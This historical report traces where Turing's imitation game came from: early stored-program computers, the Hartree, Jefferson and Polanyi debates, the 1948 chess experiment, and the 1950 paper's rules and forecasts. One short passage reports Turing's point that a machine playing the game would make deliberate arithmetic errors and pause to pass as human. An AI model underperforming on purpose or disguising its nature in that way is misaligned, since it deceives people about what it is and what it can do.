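# The origins of the Turing test and the first machines meant to understand human language

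## What a computer could do in 1950, and what understanding language would require

The Turing test is a way of judging a machine by its conversation. It goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed to drop the question of whether machines can think and ask instead how well a machine would do at the "imitation game". In that game, an interrogator puts typed questions to two hidden players and must tell them apart, and a machine takes the place of one of them. The name "Turing test" came later and usually refers to a version where the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human.

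No computer in 1950 could play Turing's imitation game, but between 1954 and 1972 researchers wrote programs that translated Russian sentences, answered questions about baseball results, solved algebra problems stated in English, talked like a psychotherapist and moved toy blocks on command. This report covers where Turing got the idea of testing a machine by talking to it, how much those programs could really do with language, and whether the work influenced computer science as a whole or was a sideline in a field shaped by formal logic, circuit design and numerical calculation. The answers depend a good deal on what a computer was in 1950 and on what people mean when they say that a computer understands a sentence.

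### The clerk and the book of rules

In 1950 the word "computer" could still mean a clerk who did long calculations by hand, and Turing used such a clerk to explain the electronic computer. The clerk follows fixed rules from a book, with no authority to depart from them, and has as much paper as the work needs. The rule book changes with each new job. An electronic computer has three parts. The store corresponds to the clerk's paper, rule book and memory. The executive unit does the individual operations, such as multiplying two numbers. The control makes the machine follow the right instructions in the right order.

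The machine holds its rules in the store as numbers. Turing's example is an instruction to add the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302 and put the sum back in 4302. The machine might hold this as 6809430217, which is the two positions followed by 17, the code for this kind of addition. The control normally takes instructions in the order they are stored, but some instructions redirect it. In another of Turing's examples, the control goes to position 6707 if position 4505 contains a zero, and otherwise continues to the next instruction. A program is a list of such instructions. Turing explained that to write one, you ask a human computer how he does the job and translate his answer into an instruction table.

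Conditional jumps let a short program do a long job. Turing's *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, which he gave in 1947 and which first appeared in print in 1986, has a nice case: division on the ACE, a machine then at the design stage at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The ACE was to have no special circuit for dividing. To find 1/*a* it would start from a guess *u* and keep replacing *u* with

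*u* + *u*(1 − *au*)

until 1 − *au*, which measures the error, came close enough to zero. If the first error lies between −1 and 1, each round squares it. With *a* = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, the next guesses are 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.24999936. The same few instructions serve for every round, and a conditional jump ends the loop. Turing compared this to an aeroplane that circles an aerodrome and asks permission to land after each circle. A job that might have needed its own circuit had become a matter of writing.

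### Stored programs and universal machines

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. The instruction 6809430217, for example, is a ten-digit number like any other, so it can sit in memory beside the numbers it works on. An operator can give such a machine a new job by feeding in new numbers, whereas the American ENIAC of the mid-1940s, in its original form, needed people to rearrange cables and switches. A program can also change its own instructions as it runs by doing arithmetic on them.

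The phrase "stored program" is newer than the idea, and its meaning is vague. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014), could not find it in any publication of the 1940s. Their earliest example comes from a small team at IBM in 1949, which needed to distinguish a program in electronic memory from one wired on a plugboard. They point out that the phrase conveys very little if read literally, since a machine can only run a program that is stored in some form, even if only as holes in a tape. They also quote the historian Doron Swade, who asked pioneers and fellow historians why the stored program mattered so much and got a different answer from each.

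Nothing in such a memory marks a number as a number, so a computer that could store numbers could also store text. Programmers of the Manchester machine usually wrote their code in teleprinter symbols, each of which stood for five binary digits, according to the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Mark 1*. A letter and a piece of an instruction could therefore be identical in memory.

A digital computer could also imitate other machines. Turing used the term "discrete state machine" for any device that jumps from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel with three positions that makes a third of a turn every second, with a lever that can hold it still and a lamp that lights in one of the positions. A table with six entries, one for each combination of position and lever setting (on or off), determines all the wheel's later movements. A digital computer given that table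 can work out what the wheel would do next. With a much longer table, it can do the same for a more complicated machine, provided that it has enough storage and runs fast enough.

A universal machine can do the work of any other computing machine once it has a description of that machine. Turing explained in 1947 that the complexity of the machine to be imitated goes into the description, and the universal machine itself stays as simple as before. He told BBC listeners in May 1951 that such a computer would not replace a bulldozer, but it would replace "any rival design of calculating machine".

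Nobody therefore had to invent special hardware for conversation. If some discrete state machine could hold a conversation, an ordinary computer with enough storage and the right program could too. But someone still had to find that program. Universality also does not show that a table can describe a human speaker, as Turing admitted in the same broadcast. His argument that a computer could behave like a brain assumed that calculation could in principle predict what a brain will do, and he mentioned that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied this because of quantum indeterminacy.

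### The size of the Manchester machine

The computer Turing had in mind in 1950 was the one at Manchester, where he had held a post since 1948. He put its storage capacity at about 165,000 binary digits, or bits, which is roughly 20 kilobytes. In five-bit teleprinter code, that is 33,000 characters, or about 5,500 words of English. A long magazine article would fill it, leaving no room for a program to read the text. A phone with eight gigabytes of working memory holds nearly 400,000 times as much. Turing himself used paper for comparison. A hundred sheets, each with 50 lines of 30 decimal digits, would hold about as much as three Manchester machines.

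Turing's itemised count of the Manchester machine's storage comes to 174,380 bits, most of it on a magnetic drum with 64 tracks of 2,560 bits each. But the University of Manchester history reports that the engineers never had more than 47 tracks in operation, which reduces the drum's capacity to about 120,000 bits. The eight electronic tubes in Turing's count held 10,240 bits in total, enough for a single page of English, and programs had to copy material from the drum to the tubes as needed. People used the machine to work on Mersenne primes, the Riemann hypothesis and calculations in optics. Turing's paper described it as "now working", but it had shut down in the summer of 1950, a few months before the paper was published.

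Turing regarded memory as the main shortage. The ACE was to have about 200,000 bits, which he thought "probably comparable with the memory capacity of a minnow". He would have been surprised if satisfactory play at the imitation game required more than a billion bits, about 6,000 times the Manchester figure and half of what he allowed for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He based this on estimates of the brain's capacity, supposing that most of it is used for visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher kinds of thinking. His figure is weak evidence of how much memory conversation requires, but it does show how far he thought the machines he had were from the one he was imagining.

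### One sentence, two orders

Instructions like 6809430217 belong to a formal language, a set of strings of symbols defined exactly by stated rules. Programming languages and the notations of logic are also formal languages. In Turing's code, each string stands for one operation, and the machine performs that operation whatever the programmer intended. If one digit is changed, giving 6809430317, the instruction is still valid but adds to the wrong number. Turing said in 1947 that a computer interprets what it is told "without any sense of humour or sense of proportion". He thought people could in principle communicate with it in any language, as long as the language was exact.

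English is not. It is a natural language, one that people grow up speaking, and nobody laid down its rules in advance. Its sentences quite often allow more than one reading. A good specimen comes from Terry Winograd's *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973), which describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that moved simulated toy blocks in response to typed English. One of the orders was:

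*Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box.*

The syntax of a sentence is its form, as against what it means, and parsing is working out that form by rule. The verb "put" needs a thing to move and a place to move it to, and English grammar allows two ways of finding them here:

- put [the blue pyramid] on [the block in the box]
- put [the blue pyramid on the block] in [the box]

In the first grouping, "in the box" specifies which block is meant. In the second, "in the box" is the destination, and "on the block" specifies which pyramid is meant. The words have the same dictionary meanings in both, so a bigger dictionary would not help. A perfect parser that used only grammar would return both structures and have no way to choose between them.

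Semantics concerns what the sentence means, and this one could mean either of two commands. To choose between them, a hearer has to look at the table, because nothing in the sentence shows whether the pyramid is already on a block. In Winograd's scene no blue pyramid stood on a block, so the second grouping had nothing to refer to, and the program chose the first. If the pyramid had been on a block, the same sentence might well have called for the second.

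Talk about a tabletop depends on few such facts, but ordinary talk depends on a supply of them with no obvious end. Winograd gives the example of a sentence about Sam and Bill, who hoped to treat some girls to a film, "but they didn't have any money". Grammatically, "they" could mean the girls, but a reader takes it to mean Sam and Bill because, by custom, whoever does the inviting pays. A program that got this right in general would need to know customs, prices and motives as well as grammar, and somebody would have to write all of it down in a form as exact as the machine instruction 6809430217.

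### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Suppose somebody types the order about the pyramid and a program responds. Whether the program understood the order depends on the standard used for understanding, and people have used at least four.

The least demanding requirement is a fitting reply. A program that answered "OK" to everything could meet it here without any grammar or blocks. Longer questioning makes the trick harder to keep up, and Turing relied on this. He likened his game to an oral examination, which shows whether a pupil really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". If a machine could defend the wording of its own sonnet under sustained questioning, he thought, even a sceptic would hesitate to call it an easy contrivance. His argument seems fair for a long and searching examination, but much weaker for a short and friendly one. Winograd warned that a program's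 output can be deceptive, because its author may have picked a problem that happens to suit a special-purpose solution. He named two earlier programs, ELIZA and STUDENT, as impressive for roughly that reason.

Another test is whether the program translates the sentence into a formal query or command. For example, it might turn the related question "Which block in the box supports the blue pyramid?" into "find every *x* such that *x* is a block, *x* is in the box, and *x* supports the blue pyramid." This query has only one reading, so the program must resolve any ambiguity in the English to produce it, and an observer can check the translation without relying on how natural the reply sounds. But the program needs to know very little about blocks to do this, because the translation would work just as well if another symbol replaced the one for "block" throughout.

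Understanding also requires inferring things the order does not state. Once the program has carried out the order, there is a pyramid inside the box, because the pyramid is on the block and the block is in the box. A program that can answer "Is there a pyramid in the box?" may have drawn that conclusion from those two facts, or it may only have looked up an entry that its programmer put there. It can be hard to tell which without knowing how the program works.

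The simulated arm also acts on instructions. It picks up the right pyramid and sets it on the right block, first clearing a space if something is in the way, and any mistakes show on the screen. In 1950 Turing sketched how a machine might use inference to act on words. A teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine stores the fact that the teacher said so. It also stores the statement that everything the teacher says is true. From these it derives the order itself as an established fact, and it is built to start on any order established in this way. But a machine can also act on language without parsing or inference, for example by lifting whatever is under its arm each time it receives the words "pick up".

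A program can thus do one of these well and another not at all, and a single verdict on whether it "understood English" hides the difference. The fair way to judge the programs of 1954 to 1972 is to examine each on all four: the replies it gave, the formal expressions it built, the conclusions it could draw and the actions it could take.

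## How Turing came to test machines by conversation, 1946 to 1950

For most of the 1940s, Turing used chess as his example of machine intelligence. His interest in mechanical chess went back to his war work, and in his design report for the ACE he asked whether the machine could play. In 1948 he described an experiment in which a chess player has to guess whether his opponent is a man or a machine. In his 1950 version of the game, the hidden player answers typed questions about a sonnet instead. Between the two versions, three Fellows of the Royal Society argued against his claims for computers, and historians disagree about how much they influenced the 1950 game.

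### The quarrel over "electronic brains"

In November 1946 Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and computer pioneer, wrote to *The Times* to complain about the phrase "electronic brain", which journalists had started to use for machines like the ACE. He wrote that such machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) treats this letter as the start of a dispute that continued after Turing published his paper.

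*The Daily Telegraph* interviewed both men for an article published on the same day as the letter. Hartree said that the machine would always require a great deal of thought from its operator, and that the recent fashion for decrying human reason was a path that "leads straight to Nazism". Turing predicted that people would one day, perhaps in 30 years, put a question to the machine as easily as to a man. The prediction is a reporter's paraphrase, and it doesn't require the machine to fool anyone. But it shows that Turing was already comparing questioning a machine with questioning a man, three years before he met most of the arguments that historians credit with turning him toward conversation as a test.

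Turing answered Hartree in his February 1947 lecture on the ACE. He granted that a computer that departed from its instructions would simply have made a mistake. But people had so far given computers only jobs they had thought out in detail, and he asked whether this had to continue. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he said. A stored-program computer could do this by altering its own instructions. The programmer would still have written the first version, but after enough alterations he might not know in detail what the machine was going to do.

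In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves argues that this quarrel with Hartree at least pushed Turing toward the idea of machine learning, since he finds no mention of learning in anything Turing wrote about machine intelligence before November 1946. Later that month, Turing discussed how the brain changes its own circuits in a letter to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby. The timing fits, but Ashby was working on how brains adapt, so the subject could just as easily have come from Ashby.

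### The chess experiment of 1948

In the summer of 1948 Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory. One way to make a thinking machine, he suggested, would be to take a whole man and replace every part with machinery, including television cameras, microphones and wheels. He thought this too slow and impracticable. He preferred a "brain" with hardly any body, which would need something to do that a body is not required for. He listed five fields:

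- games such as chess, noughts and crosses, bridge and poker
- the learning of languages
- translation
- cryptography
- mathematics

Turing favored games and cryptography because they "require little contact with the outside world". He wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive of the five fields, "since it is the most human of these activities", but he doubted that it was feasible because it seemed to rely too heavily on "sense organs and locomotion". A child learns the word "cup" by seeing cups and picking them up, and Turing's bodiless machine could not do much of that.

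So Turing settled on chess, which he could try without a computer by using what he called a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules with pencil and paper. He said that playing chess against one gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive".

The report closes with an experiment that needs three people. A and C are rather poor chess players. B works the paper machine, and should ideally be a mathematician and a chess player so that he can follow the rules reasonably fast. C plays a game against either A or the paper machine, with moves passed between two rooms, and has to say which it is. Turing expected that C "may find it quite difficult to tell". He said this was an idealised version of an experiment he had done, but he gave no results.

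This setup already has much of the later game. The judge cannot see his opponent and has to tell human from machine by performance alone, with a real human for comparison. Turing also chose a weak player as judge, who would find the difference harder to spot, much as he later wanted no experts on machines among his interrogators.

The main thing missing from the chess game is language. C can only probe his opponent by making another move, and the rules of chess limit the possible replies. An interrogator with a teleprinter can ask about poetry, then arithmetic, then breakfast. C also faces one opponent at a time, while the interrogator in the opening version of the 1950 game questions a man and a woman together, one of whom is trying to help him.

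Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's writings, called the chess experiment the earliest description of a restricted form of the imitation game. Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, says that the experiment's layout is "exactly the same" as that of the Turing test. That is true of the simpler version Turing described in his later broadcasts, where a jury questions a single hidden respondent, but not of the three-player game that opens the 1950 paper. Still, Turing had written down a blind comparison of human and machine a year before the arguments of 1949, so his critics that year can explain at most the changes he made to it.

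### Lovelace, the sonnet and the tortoise

In his book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, published around June 1949, Hartree quoted what Ada Lovelace had written in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said that it had no pretensions to originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree thought she had made his own point a century before him. But he also wrote that it might be possible to build electronic equipment that could learn, and he called this a "stimulating and exciting question". He did not think that any machine built or planned at the time could learn.

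Turing quoted this passage in 1950 and answered it under the heading "Lady Lovelace's objection". Hartree's influence on the paper is therefore easy to document, but it appears in Turing's discussion of learning, which fills the last quarter of the text. Hartree's argument gives no reason to test machines by conversation rather than by chess.

Geoffrey Jefferson (1949), in *The mind of mechanical man*, is a better candidate. The paper was his Lister Oration, which he gave at the Royal College of Surgeons in London on 9 June, when he was professor of neurosurgery at Manchester. Jefferson said he would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto because of "thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He wanted a machine that really felt pleasure or grief, because just signalling them would be "an easy contrivance".

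Jefferson also cited René Descartes, who had argued in 1637 that conversation would expose even a machine that looked and moved like a human. In Jefferson's summary, a parrot repeated only what people had taught it and "never used words to express its own thoughts". Jefferson located the "sudden and mysterious leap" from the highest animal to man in the speech areas of the brain.

The physiologist Grey Walter built small electromechanical "tortoises" that responded to their surroundings. Jefferson imagined one that shied away from bright light, cold and loud noises, and was so lifelike that a good demonstrator might lead credulous people to exclaim "This is indeed a tortoise." But another tortoise, he thought, would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". He argued that nobody could explain animals or men from their nerves alone, and that sex hormones in particular introduce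 peculiarities of behaviour that are "often as inexplicable as they are impressive".

*The Times* reported the lecture the next day and asked the Manchester computing laboratory for a reply. Turing told the paper that he saw no reason why a computer should not enter any field the human intellect normally covers, "and eventually compete on equal terms". He did not exclude even sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine". Within days, a Catholic priest wrote to *The Times* urging scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. An editorial in the *British Medical Journal* did the same, and suggested that he probably did not mean the remark about sonnets "to be taken too seriously".

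### Two seminars in Manchester

Dorothy Emmet, the professor of philosophy at Manchester, called a seminar on the mind and the computing machine for 27 October 1949. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had moved to a chair in social studies, sent round a statement beforehand. Blum (2010) prints the statement with the minutes of the meeting in *Michael Polanyi*.

Polanyi assumed that a computing machine can do exactly what a formalised logical procedure, which handles symbols by exact rules, can do. Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent system of this kind for arithmetic contains a formula that it can neither prove nor disprove. Polanyi said that a mathematician who reflects on Gödel's proof sees that the formula is true and adds it to the axioms. The enlarged system then has an undecided formula of its own, so the process never ends. Polanyi concluded that nobody could reduce this process to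 rules, so no machine could carry it out.

Polanyi then used a passage from Kant to extend the argument beyond mathematics. Kant argued that a rule for applying rules would need yet another rule, so people eventually have to use judgement, which they can practise but nobody can teach. Polanyi thought this meant that nobody could build judgement into a machine.

Someone wrote objections on a surviving copy of the statement. Polanyi had said that our minds do not share the limits of a formal language, and the comment there is "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes." Blum thinks the handwriting could be Turing's.

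Copeland later edited the seminar's rough minutes as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, with Turing and others listed as authors. The minutes begin with a reply to Polanyi by Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought Turing to Manchester. Newman said that the extra formulas follow a definite rule, so a machine can produce them too. He thought that logic could not settle whether the mind is a machine, and that people should investigate the question experimentally. He was interested in whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper.

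Polanyi insisted that a machine is "fully specifiable, while a mind is not". Turing replied that people only call the mind unspecifiable because nobody has specified it yet. He said it would be impossible to find the program in even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain. Turing also said that a machine which reaches a contradiction can go back and look at what led to it. When Jefferson asked whether human beings do that, Turing answered that mathematicians do.

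Nobody in these minutes mentions chess, sonnets or a test by conversation. The nearest thing to a test is Newman's question about Gödel's paper. The minutes don't support Gonçalves's claim, made in both of his papers, that Turing brought up chess that evening and Polanyi dismissed it because its rules can be specified. Gonçalves bases the claim on Polanyi's 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*. In it, Polanyi recalled that Turing's contribution to the 1949 symposium showed that a machine could go on asserting Gödel's formulas as new axioms. Polanyi then added that a machine can play "a routine game of chess" automatically, and can perform any art "to the extent to which the rules of the art can be specified".

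Polanyi made that remark in 1958, and he did not say that Turing had talked about chess. His statement for the seminar doesn't mention chess either. The minutes are clearly incomplete, since they attribute the argument about Gödel's formulas to Newman and record no such contribution from Turing. So chess may well have come up, but nobody has produced a document from 1949 that shows it did.

The evidence for a second meeting is a Christmas postcard. Jules Bogue, a chemical industrialist and a neighbour of Newman's, sent it to the American cybernetician Warren McCulloch and wrote about "an amusing evening discussion" a few days earlier with Turing, Newman, Polanyi, Jefferson and others. Years later Jefferson remembered that Turing had come to dinner after a meeting in the philosophy department and cycled home after midnight through "winter's rain".

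From this evidence, Gonçalves suggests that Jefferson drew Turing's attention to the Lister Oration that night. He argues partly that the October minutes "do not show any exchange between Jefferson and Turing", but this is wrong, because the minutes include the joke about mathematicians. The rain and the postcard are better evidence that the dinner was in December. It is a guess that Jefferson gave Turing a copy of his lecture the same evening.

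Turing had a copy of the oration, which is now at King's College, Cambridge, in an envelope with an article Jefferson published in September 1949 on where Descartes located the soul. According to Gonçalves, two passages are heavily marked in pencil, the demand for a sonnet and the account of Descartes. Gonçalves also reports that the college's catalogue attributes the marks to Turing, although Turing's friend and executor Robin Gandy owned the copy at one time too. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, concludes that Turing probably knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote his own.

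The 1950 paper is stronger evidence of the link to Jefferson than the pencil lines are. Turing quoted Jefferson's demands in full and had his imaginary machine defend a sonnet under questioning. His phrase for learning without understanding, "parrot fashion", also sounds much like Jefferson's parrot. He attributed to Jefferson the objection that machines lack consciousness, although Emmet had raised it too in October.

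### Was conversation a concession?

Gonçalves believes that Turing dropped chess because it did not impress Polanyi, and took up conversation because Jefferson had treated speech as the mark of human intelligence. In his 2024 paper, Gonçalves calls the choice of language "yet another concession to Jefferson" and, in this case, also to Polanyi.

The word "concession" is half right in Jefferson's case. His lecture very likely explains why the machine in Turing's paper discusses a sonnet, and perhaps why it has to talk at all. But "concession" suggests that Turing gave up a position, and he had already written in 1948 that language would be the most impressive field for a machine. His objection then was practical, because he did not see how a machine without a body could learn a language. That objection doesn't apply to an imaginary machine, which can be assumed to have learned already. Jefferson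 seems instead to have given Turing a reason to use an idea he had put aside.

The case for Polanyi is much weaker. The evidence about chess is missing, and Blum notes that Polanyi later dismissed the new game as the question of whether a computer could "deceive us as to its own nature" as successfully as a human. He thought more highly of a technical paper on logic that Turing had published before the war.

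Gonçalves's boldest suggestion is that Turing used the man and the woman in the 1950 game to answer Jefferson, who had tied behaviour to sex hormones and put a real tortoise next to a fake one. On this reading, a machine has to imitate a woman while a real woman helps the interrogator to expose it. If the machine succeeds, hormones are not needed for that kind of behaviour. Gonçalves points out that Turing's tests of 1948, 1951 and 1952 do not include this second player. He adds that Turing, as a gay man in postwar England, had reason to doubt that hormones dictate how men and women behave.

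No document supports this story, attractive as it is, and Gonçalves accepts that Turing never mentioned the tortoise in the paper. The comparison also does not quite fit. Jefferson's real tortoise detects the fake, so its counterpart in Turing's game is the interrogator, not the woman. Turing did not need Jefferson to give him the idea of setting a genuine human against the machine, because player A already had that role in the chess experiment. Parlour games in which a man pretends to be a woman would be a simpler source.

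Gonçalves cites one other text in which Turing connects thinking machines with sex, a letter from early 1952, when the police were investigating Turing. In it, Turing feared that people would argue, "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think." The letter shows that he expected prejudice against him to count against his argument, but he wrote it two years after designing the game, so it cannot show what he had in mind then.

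Other historians have been more cautious, or less interested. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, called the man-woman game "a red herring" and one of the few unclear passages in the paper. He later wrote that Polanyi encouraged Turing to publish, a much smaller role than Gonçalves gives him. On his website, *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Hodges describes Jefferson's lecture and Turing's reply in *The Times* as background to the paper. Copeland stresses the continuity with 1948. In his introduction to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC discussion in which Turing and Jefferson took part, he treats Jefferson as an opponent whose argument from consciousness Turing had rebutted.

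Jonathan Swinton, who wrote a book about Turing's years in Manchester, holds the view closest to Gonçalves's. His book says that "Jefferson's obtuseness" provoked Turing into inventing the test, but Gonçalves complains that it doesn't explain why he thinks so. On his website, in *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, Swinton says more cautiously that an obtuse participant "may well have provoked" the paper, but that we don't really know what effect the October seminar had.

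Copeland and Swinton could both be right. Turing had the blind comparison by 1948, and Jefferson could have provoked him into replacing chess moves with questions about poetry. The evidence supports little more than that, and it is still unknown where Turing got the idea of using a man and a woman in the game.

### Gandy's recollection

Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and only doctoral student, recalled in the 1990s that Turing meant the 1950 paper "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". Turing wanted philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently and were not merely calculating engines. He wrote the paper quickly and enjoyed it, unlike his mathematical papers. Gandy remembered him reading passages aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle".

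Gandy's account carries weight because he was there, but he wrote it more than forty years later. In the passage that Gonçalves quotes, he doesn't name Jefferson or Polanyi, or say why Turing chose conversation. His account does fit Turing's situation in Manchester, which gave Turing good reason to want to win people over. Swinton (2024), in *Prepare Problems for the Brain to Solve*, describes Turing in 1950 as intellectually on his own. Newman never did any research on the computer, the engineers had taken control of it, and the mathematical effort was going into numerical calculation instead of the work on logic that had brought Turing there.

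Propaganda would also explain why he changed the test without giving up on chess. A machine that discusses its own sonnet is a better example for philosophers than one that plays passable chess, but it did not help anyone decide what to build first. On the last page of the 1950 paper, Turing considered starting either with an abstract activity like chess or by giving a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teaching it English as one teaches a child. He did not know which was right and thought "both approaches should be tried". By 1953 he was writing about chess again.

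## The imitation game as Turing published it, and the disputes over what it tests

Turing's paper came out in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. He began with the question "Can machines think?" and abandoned it within a paragraph. Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". Turing wrote that if these came from ordinary usage, the question would have to be settled by something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd, so he proposed a game instead.

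### The rules, and how the players change

In the opening game, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit in a separate room from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex. Ideally a teleprinter links the two rooms, so that the players' voices don't reveal their sex. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, and must decide which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, a woman's short cut of the time, with the longest strands about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth. She can add "I am the woman, don't listen to him!", but the man can type the same thing.

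Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. On this wording, the machine only has to fool the interrogator as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. If men succeed in three games out of ten, the machine needs only three as well.

He restated the question several times in the next ten pages or so, and the players change as he goes:

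| Place in the paper | Player A | Player B | The question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | a man | a woman | Which is which? |
| Section 1 | a machine | apparently still a woman | Does the interrogator go wrong as often as before? |
| Section 3 | an imaginable digital computer | unspecified | Would any such computer do well? |
| Section 5 | a digital computer | the machine it mimics | Can the interrogator tell them apart? (Turing's answer is no.) |
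| End of section 5 | one particular computer, with enough storage and speed and the right program | a man | Can it play A's part satisfactorily? |
| Section 6 | a computer of about the year 2000 | unspecified | How often will an average interrogator be right after five minutes? |
| Section 6, reply to Jefferson | a machine | nobody | Can it hold its own in an oral examination? |

Some of these changes matter to the argument. Computers already existed in 1950, so a reader might wonder why Turing didn't try the game. He answered that he was asking about imaginable computers, not existing ones. He then used universality to narrow the question to a single machine, which made it mostly a question about programs.

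### Why the players type

In one of the specimen exchanges, the interrogator asks the hidden player to add 34957 to 70764. The player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the right answer is 105721. Turing did not comment on the mistake, and it could be his own slip. But it fits his later argument in the paper that an interrogator might hope to expose a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, so a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. The long pause would also help disguise a machine as a person.

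Another question sets a small chess problem. The interrogator has only a king, on its home square, and the hidden player has a rook and a king facing the interrogator's. After 15 seconds the player gives checkmate by moving the rook to the far end of the board. The player had earlier declined to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying that he never could write poetry. In a few typed lines the questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess, and Turing thought that questions and answers could bring in almost any field of human endeavour.

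Typing also excludes physical qualities, which Turing did not want to test. He saw little point in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast about their strength, but the interrogator cannot ask them to lift anything. The game therefore judges a machine by its replies, and inference or knowledge counts only if the replies show it. It does not test whether a machine can carry out an order in the physical world.

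Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail because it thinks so differently from a man. Turing called this objection "very strong", but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. In his introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland concludes from this passage that Turing could not have meant the game as a definition of thinking, since a machine that thinks might lose. At most, winning is enough to show thinking, and some later critics dispute even that, arguing that a vast table of stored replies could win.

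### What 70 per cent means

Turing predicted that in about fifty years people could program computers with about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) of storage to play the game so well that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification".

An interrogator who learned nothing from the conversation and tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time. If interrogators see through the machine in a fraction *k* of games and toss a coin in the rest, they are right in *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of all games. Setting this equal to 0.7 gives *k* = 0.4. Turing was in effect predicting that the interrogator would learn nothing useful in the five minutes in at least six games out of ten.

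This figure is a forecast of how far machines would get by a certain date, and Turing did not call it a pass mark. The standard in the paper's opening section is how often the interrogator errs when the game is played between a man and a woman, which nobody had measured. People have often confused the forecast with this standard, and some have even reversed the figure, reporting that the machine was to fool interrogators 70 per cent of the time.

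Turing considered the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But his second forecast was that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

### Consciousness and surprise

Nearly half of the paper deals with nine objections. Turing offered consolation rather than argument to people who find the idea of thinking machines too dreadful to believe, and suggested they seek that consolation in the transmigration of souls. He responded more fully to Jefferson's demand that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it really felt.

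Turing argued that this demand, taken to the extreme, means the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, people instead keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing wanted to extend the convention to a machine that could talk well enough.

Turing's example is an oral examination on a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. To give these answers, a machine would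 need to know metre, some Dickens, and what people ordinarily mean by a phrase.

The argument works well against somebody who accepts only first-hand feeling as evidence, but less well against somebody who credits other people with feelings partly because they have bodies and brains like his own. Jefferson expressed roughly the latter view on the radio in 1952, when he called man "essentially a chemical machine" and talked about hunger, fatigue and sexual urges. Turing thought there was some mystery about consciousness, but that one could answer his question without solving that mystery.

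Turing gave several answers to Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. He argued that the Engine was a universal machine, so if any discrete state machine can learn, the Engine could have learned too, given enough storage and speed. Another version of the objection is that a machine can never "take us by surprise". Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he worked out what to expect in a hurry. He thought the claim came from a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences.

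Turing also had a demonstration, a small program on the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to study the replies and predict what it would do with a new number. In May 1951 he told radio listeners that a machine does only what we order it to do, but that we need not know what our orders will lead to, any more than a gardener has to understand germination.

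These answers refute the idea that a programmer must foresee everything a machine does, but they don't show that a machine can originate anything. A program that scrambles sixteen-figure numbers is unpredictable, yet nobody would call it inventive. Turing based his argument that machines can originate things on their ability to learn.

### The child machine

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he calculated, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish a program for the game, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", so he wanted a quicker method. Their work would total about 10⁹ digits, which matches his storage figure.

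Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He imagined the child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." If so, the child program might be fairly easy to write, and teaching it might take about as much work as teaching a human child. Nobody would get the program right on the first try, so the experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, and change it. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. It should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it.

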